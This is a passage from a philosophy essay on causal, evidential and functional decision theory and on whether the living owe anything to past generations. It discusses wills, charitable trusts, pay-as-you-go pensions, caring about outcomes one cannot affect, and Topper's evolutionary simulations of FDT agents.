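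The calculation treats the dollar the man would have paid as if he had paid it. But he kept it, so nobody invested it for 4,349 years, and his willingness to make a deal has not made the living any richer. FDT does not imply that they owe him anything either, because he had no way to make the exchange and so would have acted the same whatever he predicted about people today.

Hanson proposes letting people make such bargains and enforcing them. He imagines an English court allowing long-term trusts in 1300, and the earliest ones growing a billionfold by 1800, a return of only about 4.2% a year. Enforceable trusts would replace a hypothetical trade with an actual contract, which CDT can handle. But Hanson assumes that nobody steals the funds, and the living would have more reason to seize them as they grew. Something similar may yet happen on a smaller scale, since US law now recognises dynasty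 trusts, which can hold a family's wealth forever.

### Wills, trusts and customs

Honouring past generations would be a real trade with them only if they had modelled how later people would decide and had done more for posterity because of what they concluded. The living would also have to be able to identify what those generations wanted in return.

A will usually states its terms clearly, and many people save more because they expect their heirs to get the money. But a man who makes a will doesn't need to predict how his heirs will reason. By signing, he gives an executor powers that a court will uphold. The will is therefore a causal commitment device, because it changes what other people can do or the consequences of doing it. Heirs who dislike a condition can often refuse the gift. The public also has a causal reason to uphold wills. As one of Chen's readers observed, people would have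 less motive to earn and invest if the state confiscated all their property at death.

A charitable trust can outlast everyone its founder knew, which makes it harder for him to predict whether his wishes will be followed. A comment on *Ancestor Worship is Efficient* reproduces an account by a fellow of New College, Oxford. William of Wykeham, Bishop of Winchester, founded the college in 1379, chiefly so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them and nobody else if its income failed. By the time of the account, the college had one chaplain and no clerks, and offered two prayers a year for him. The fellow, who was not a believer, admitted to "a twinge of guilt".

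Wykeham clearly acted on his expectations, and the college still benefits. But he presumably expected later fellows to share his faith. He is unlikely to have anticipated the reasoning of a fellow who thinks purgatory does not exist, so under FDT that fellow has no reason to pray as his half of a trade. The fellow might still owe Wykeham something for other reasons, such as having accepted a post that Wykeham's money pays for.

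What Wykeham wanted in return is also less clear than it seems. He wanted prayers because he thought they would shorten his time in purgatory. A reply to Chen describes a similar difficulty with Alex, who at 20 vows to support a charity every month and at 30 learns that it does more harm than good. Alex made the vow to improve the world and would not have made it with the later evidence, so breaking it now seems to serve its purpose. Chen answered a related argument by saying that a person who promised to go to the gym and now feels lazy can't assume his earlier self would release him. A sensible test is whether the earlier person would have accepted the reason for breaking the promise. That is easier to judge when the reason is a fire at the gym than when it is the six centuries of religious change since Wykeham.

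Cultural wishes, such as that one's descendants keep a language or a religion, are the hardest to treat as terms of a trade. Ancestors wanted incompatible things, and most left no record of what they would have done differently if they had expected their wishes to be respected less. *Acausal Normalcy* proposes looking for norms that many agents could endorse instead of striking bargains one at a time, but somebody would still have to decide which of the ancestors' wishes a norm covers. One commenter on the essay suggests that if past people valued monogamy only because it limited disease, the living can cooperate with them without practising it. If they valued it for its own sake, the living might have to give it some weight, though many people probably never distinguished between these two reasons.

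Some evidence suggests that expecting respect from descendants once changed what people did for them. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by Gwern, draws on histories of property and religion. In early Greece and Rome, a man needed male descendants to look after his soul, so he had a strong motive to have sons. Families held land partly as a trust for the dead and the unborn, and often could not sell it. Gwern contrasts this with people today, who neglect graves, ignore wills when it suits them, and may not know their great-grandparents' names. But the older customs worked through upbringing, ritual and rules about land, which all acted causally on the next generation. They also mainly benefited a man's own line.

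Much of what the living inherit was not given in exchange for anything. In *Why We Need Future Generations* (2023), the philosopher Fausto Corvino notes that people who built the first railways mostly wanted to use them. Later generations got the lines because they outlasted their builders. The builders would probably have laid the same track even if their descendants were going to despise them.

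### Treating the last generation as one hopes to be treated

A generation can have a reason to honour its predecessors even if it owes them nothing. Under indirect reciprocity, someone who receives a benefit can reciprocate by benefiting someone other than the giver. *Three Models of Intergenerational Reciprocity* (Gosseries 2009) includes a descending version, in which people pass on to their successors something like what they received from their predecessors, and an ascending version, in which they give to their predecessors and hope that their successors will do the same for them.

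Pay-as-you-go pensions, in which current workers pay for current pensioners, are the usual example of the ascending version. In *Intergenerational and Intragenerational Cooperation*, Heath uses them to illustrate the game theory result that self-interested generations can sustain cooperation indefinitely if each overlaps with the next. Each generation of workers pays because the next could refuse to support people who hadn't paid.

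Suppose each worker pays 10, and income is worth one and a half times as much to her in old age as it is now. If the next generation is *n* times as large as hers, she will receive 10*n*, which is worth 15*n* to her today. She gains from the arrangement only if *n* is above 2/3. Corvino makes the same point about shrinking populations, where workers may do better to stop paying and save for themselves.

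A similar rule could protect the wishes of the dead if each generation honoured its predecessors' wishes unless those predecessors had failed to honour their own predecessors. If a generation gives up 10 units of value to follow the rule and values having its own wishes honoured at 100, it gains 90 by complying. This works under CDT because complying causes its successors to honour its wishes. It requires successors to know what their predecessors did, and people to care about outcomes they will not live to see. It also fails if everyone knows which generation will be the last. That generation has no successors to reward it, so it honours nobody, which removes the previous generation's reason to comply, and so on back to the first.

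The rule is also easier to apply within a family than across a society, because children know whether their father kept his promises to his parents, but later generations will not check each citizen's record. One of Chen's readers doubted that honouring other people's last wishes was an effective way to secure his own. He thought he would do better to work directly for his goals or persuade more people to share them. Someone who wants a particular forest to survive, for example, would probably do more for it by setting up a well-drafted trust and convincing a few neighbours than by honouring the dead.

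To see where the non-causal theories differ from CDT, we have to set aside the effects of courts, onlookers and habits. Suppose a government could seize the estates of everyone who died before today and convince the whole population that it would never do so again. The dead have already done their saving, and the living would save as much as before. A follower of CDT would have no reason to refuse for the sake of incentives, though she might think the seizure unjust. Under FDT, she should refuse if enough of the dead had saved only because they foresaw how such a government would reason. In practice, the two theories would usually give the same answer, because nobody would believe the promise.

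EDT can add a reason when a choice is evidence about what successors will do, as the nephew's was about his children, but that isn't evidence about what predecessors have already done. The clearest case of a trade with predecessors would involve someone with no successors. Suppose the last resident of the village is deciding whether to repaint the sign on the avenue. No child will copy her and no neighbour will notice. If she feels no gratitude, she owes the repainting as part of a trade only if the woman who planted the oaks had worked out whether someone in the resident's position would repaint the sign, and would have been less likely to plant them if the answer had been no.

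## Whether a reason to act is also a reason to care

The last resident of the village has at least enjoyed the shade of the oaks, but people also care about outcomes that have brought them nothing and that they can't influence. Suppose a woman left her home valley as a small child and now lives on another continent. She hopes that the people there, who have never heard of her, will keep the valley's language alive after her death, but she has no way to get a letter or money to them. Once a year she stays up all night, alone, reciting the few songs she remembers. She assigns a utility of -5 to the lost sleep and 1,000 to the survival of the language.

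### A ritual that reaches nobody

Under any of the three decision theories, the vigil is worth its cost only if the chance of survival is more than 5/1,000, or 0.005, higher when she keeps it than when she doesn't. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, writes the theories as a single formula in which only the probability term changes. If S is the survival of the language, they measure the gap as follows:

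CDT: P(S | do(vigil)) − P(S | do(no vigil))

EDT: P(S | vigil) − P(S | no vigil)

FDT: P(S | do(D = vigil)) − P(S | do(D = no vigil))

Under CDT the gap is zero, because nothing she does affects the speakers. If *p* is her credence that the language will survive, the vigil is worth 1,000*p* − 5 and going to bed is worth 1,000*p*, so she goes to bed.

Under EDT she might stay up. If her credence in survival is 0.306 given that she keeps the vigil and 0.3 given that she doesn't, the vigil is worth 301 and going to bed is worth 300. But the evidence would have to come from something she shares with the speakers, such as an attachment to the songs, and she already knows how attached she is. Her credence in survival could also be lower given the vigil. If people turn to private rituals once they have given up on practical efforts, her vigil is evidence against survival. If her credence were lower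 by 0.005, a follower of EDT would skip the vigil even if she enjoyed it, as long as the enjoyment was worth less than 5 after subtracting the lost sleep.

Under FDT, the speakers would have to be using the same decision procedure as she is. But they are choosing which language to speak to their children, with schools and jobs in mind, while she is choosing whether to lose a night's sleep. It is hard to see why the same reasoning would settle both.

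Now suppose she doesn't care whether the language survives, so its survival is worth 0 to her. The vigil is then worth −5 under all three theories, however large the gap is, even if keeping the vigil were certain to save the language.

The theories differ about how an act must be connected to something valuable, but they take the value itself as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a common distinction between two kinds of value. Something is instrumentally good if it is fitting to value it ultimately for the sake of something else, as with hard work that brings a reward. It has final value if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares accurately subtitle their paper on FDT "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", since they extend the ways an act can serve an agent's ends without supplying the ends.

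So we cannot tell whether the woman is right to care about the language from whether EDT or CDT recommends the vigil. (Theories of well-being address whether the language's survival would be good *for her*.) She might also value the vigil for its own sake. If she values it at more than 5, and keeping it is not a bad sign for the language, all three theories recommend it. Most people who keep rituals that nobody sees probably value them for their own sake.

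### A reward for sincere caring

The woman's sister has no interest in the language. An old man from the valley wants to leave his house to someone who sincerely hopes the language will survive. The house is worth 100 to the sister. If she came to care about the language, she would also worry about it, and she values that worry at −20. The old man can tell whether people are sincere nine times in ten. Coming to care is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 to her, while staying indifferent is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10.

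If she can change what she cares about, perhaps by learning the songs and spending time with people who love them, even CDT recommends doing so, and decision theory then seems to recommend that she adopt a final value.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems, though they say they don't yet have a precise definition of fairness. This case is not one of those problems, because the old man rewards a motive rather than an act.

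A more basic objection is that the house is the wrong kind of reason to care about the language. In an example adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. His threat seems to give you a reason to value the mud, but it does not make the mud valuable. The house likewise gives the sister a reason to care about the language without showing that the language is worth caring about.

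Some philosophers think the threat is a reason only to want to value the mud, or to make yourself value it if you can, and not a reason to value it. One argument is that a fact can be a reason for a response only if someone could respond *for* that reason. If the sister cared about the language because of the house, she would be caring about the house and not about the language for its own sake. The principle fits her case, but Mark Schroeder's Nate is a counterexample. He loves surprise parties only when they really surprise him. If his friends are waiting next door, that seems to be a reason for him to go there, but he can't go for that reason without spoiling the surprise.

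Other philosophers have tried to distinguish right from wrong reasons by asking whether they concern the object or the attitude. But if the demon demands that you admire *him*, his threat is a fact about the object of your admiration and still doesn't make him admirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of philosophers now appeal to fittingness instead. An attitude is fitting when its object merits it, and mud does not merit being valued, even if you ought to value it to save your life. Some critics say they have no independent grasp of what "merits" means. This is a problem for the general theory, but it doesn't help the sister, since nobody in this dispute thinks the price of a house bears on the worth of a language.

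### Dispositions that are worth having

The philosopher David Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the person, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. Parfit (2001) sets out this view and argues against it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Gauthier's main example was keeping agreements. He thought that people reveal too much to hide an intention to cheat, so others will exclude cheats from agreements that benefit everyone. On his view, it is therefore rational to be trustworthy, and rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for the person. By the same reasoning, if caring about the language gets the sister the house, it is rational for her to act on that concern, for example by keeping a vigil of her own.

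Parfit replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines sharing a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. To stay free, Parfit makes himself someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other islander threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives go worse.

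Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats had already saved his life. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life better overall, so even on the revised view he should die for a coconut. This result is as hard to accept as FDT's advice in Bomb. Gauthier could avoid it by asking only whether having the disposition is good for someone *at the time of acting*. But trustworthiness may stop being useful once an agreement is in place, so this version would no longer support keeping a promise that one could safely break in secret. The sister's concern for the language has the same weakness, because it brings her only worry once the old man has died and she owns the house.

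Parfit also uses one of Gauthier's own examples against him. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and he conceded that those beliefs could still be false. If a reward can't make such a belief true, it is hard to see how a reward could make a language worth caring about.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, proposes a different solution, which is for agents to change their preferences and not just their dispositions. Suppose someone becomes disposed to cooperate but still prefers to cheat. Once her partner has acted, she does best to drop the disposition. If she can't, it makes her cooperate without giving her a reason to. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players can see each other's motives, each does better by coming to prefer cooperation with people who have similar preferences. Cooperating is then what she most wants to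 do, and she values it for its own sake, although she acquired the preference for selfish reasons.

This is the closest a theory of rational choice comes to supplying a final value. If the sister comes to love the language, she will no longer care about it for the sake of the house, and all three decision theories will treat its survival as one of the things she wants. But she could come to love it this way only because she already wanted the house. If she had wanted nothing, no theory could have given her a reason to start wanting something.

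If people can revise their preferences, they might be tempted to choose ones that are easy to satisfy. The woman who keeps the vigil could try to want the language to die out, since she thinks that is more likely. MacIntosh answers a general worry of this kind by pointing out that utility represents what people want and how strongly they want it, and is not a commodity for them to accumulate. The woman wants the language to survive, and wishing for its death would not help it do so.

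### Selection for a decision theory or for values

Few people choose their final values as deliberately as the sister might. Evolution may have favoured people who cared about others, much as the old man favours people who care about the language. The online essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that evolution instead favoured a way of making decisions. The essay begins with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which a perfect predictor rescues only those who will later pay it one cent, so everyone who survives pays. The essay calls this a Parfitian filter and treats natural selection as another. Parents who did too little for their children left fewer descendants, so people today tend to act on links that are not causal. To them, these acts feel like things they *should* do.

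The essay offers two explanations of why parents make sacrifices. They may value their children's welfare, or they may value only their own welfare but follow a decision theory of the kind that survives selection. According to the essay, both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is preferable because it needs fewer assumptions. The essay also applies the idea to experiments in which people still call an act wrong after the experimenters have removed every bad consequence from the story. It suggests that these people may be responding to a non-causal benefit they can't identify.

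A reader who replied to the essay thought selection had adjusted people's values but left them with an ordinary decision theory. On this view, people are bad at lying, fairly good at spotting lies, and averse to breaking promises. The hitchhiker promises sincerely, the driver reads his body language, and the hitchhiker pays because he would mind breaking his word more than losing the money. Parents care for their children because they value their children's welfare. Schwarz recommended similar values to people who want others to trust them.

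The reader's account does better when the agent has no choices left. A dying mother who can do no more for her son may still hope that he will be happy. We would expect this if she values his happiness. Decision theories rank acts, so they could not explain her hope if she valued only her own welfare. Natural selection also differs from the predictor in a way that matters for FDT. It depends on what a parent's ancestors did, not on a model of how she will reason, so it is more like the gene in the smoking case than the driver in the desert.

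Topper built a computer model to see whether selection would favour FDT. He left out EDT, which he considers flawed and unpopular. He assumes that agents can detect each other's type, though imperfectly. In the first game, a population of 10,000 plays one-off prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce, 1% die, and 0.1% switch to a random type. High scorers are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

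In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT went on to dominate. When Topper varied the accuracy of the signal, FDT agents began to take over at about 65%. At 60% or below they always defected, so they did no better than CDT agents. FDT also prevailed when CDT agents started as about nine tenths of the population, but only because some agents switched types at random. Without this switching, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

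The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Topper ran it six times with random payoffs and a predictor whose accuracy was a random value above 50%, and FDT quickly took over in three of the runs. By his formulas, a follower of FDT leaves the smaller prize only if it is less than (2*p* − 1)/*p* of the larger one, where *p* is the predictor's accuracy. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, that fraction is two thirds. If the smaller prize is worth more than that, followers of both theories take both boxes and do equally well. In a third game, where players guess two thirds of the average guess, followers of both theories survived, with FDT at about 78% of the population.

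The model shows that a readable agent can gain from following FDT, but it includes no agents who fake the signal. Suppose a rare type sent the FDT signal as often as real FDT agents do and then always defected. On Topper's figures, this type would average 7.8 in the first generation, one point more than FDT agents. Parfit raised the same problem for Gauthier when he noted that seeming trustworthy without being so is even better than being trustworthy.

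The model also doesn't settle whether the essay or the reader who replied to it is right, because every type has the same payoffs. Agents who disliked betraying each other might have spread just as well while following CDT. Topper himself suggests that norms such as honour may have evolved in humans because people can partly read each other's intentions, which fits either account. And since the payoffs determine who reproduces, selection in the model cannot favour concern for an outcome that never affects anyone's score. If evolution explains why the woman cares about speakers she will never meet, her concern is probably a by-product of attachments that helped her ancestors deal with people they met.

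### Hope and grief without anything to decide

One view is that hoping for an outcome one cannot affect needs no justification from decision theory, because decision theory compares acts and hope is an attitude. The woman's hope is fitting if the language merits her concern and might survive. If she learns that its last speaker has died, grief is fitting, even though she can do nothing more.

An example similar to one from Krister Bykvist takes this further. In it, a world contains happy egrets but never anyone capable of valuing their happiness. Their pleasure still seems good. According to a popular reply in the debate about fittingness, it is fitting for *us* to value it, although the egrets live in a merely possible world and nobody could do anything for them. If that is right, it can be reasonable to care about things we cannot affect.

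Many people find it fitting to prefer that a drowning friend be saved rather than a drowning stranger, even if neither rescue would be the better outcome. It may be fitting in the same way for her to hope so much more for the language of her childhood than for others just as rich.

The other view is that hope and grief do need a practical justification, because people have some control over them and they can make people worse off. Suppose a doctor offers the woman a pill that would end her concern for the language and save her 20 in worry. Under CDT, she evaluates the pill by her present values, including the 1,000 she places on the language. She should take it, because it saves her 20 and makes no difference to the language. Under EDT, she should refuse if taking it would lower her credence in the language's survival by more than 0.02. MacIntosh's test of whether preferences are rational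 gives the same result as CDT. A set of preferences passes only if having a different set would not satisfy the original set better. Without her concern for the language, the woman would have everything she now wants to the same degree, with less worry. Any painful concern for an outcome one cannot affect seems to fail this test, including most grief.

She might still refuse because she values remaining someone who cares about the valley at more than 20. She might also suspect that the pill would weaken attachments that do affect people, such as her habit of teaching the songs to her grandchildren. But even if taking the pill were the best thing to do, the 20 would be the wrong kind of reason against her hope. If a demon threatened to kill anyone who valued a good friend, the threat would not make the friend worthless. Similarly, the woman's worry doesn't make the language's survival less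 worth hoping for. Whether to take the pill or keep the vigil is a practical question that depends partly on her decision theory. If she follows CDT and gets nothing from the singing itself, she can skip the vigil and still hope that the language survives.
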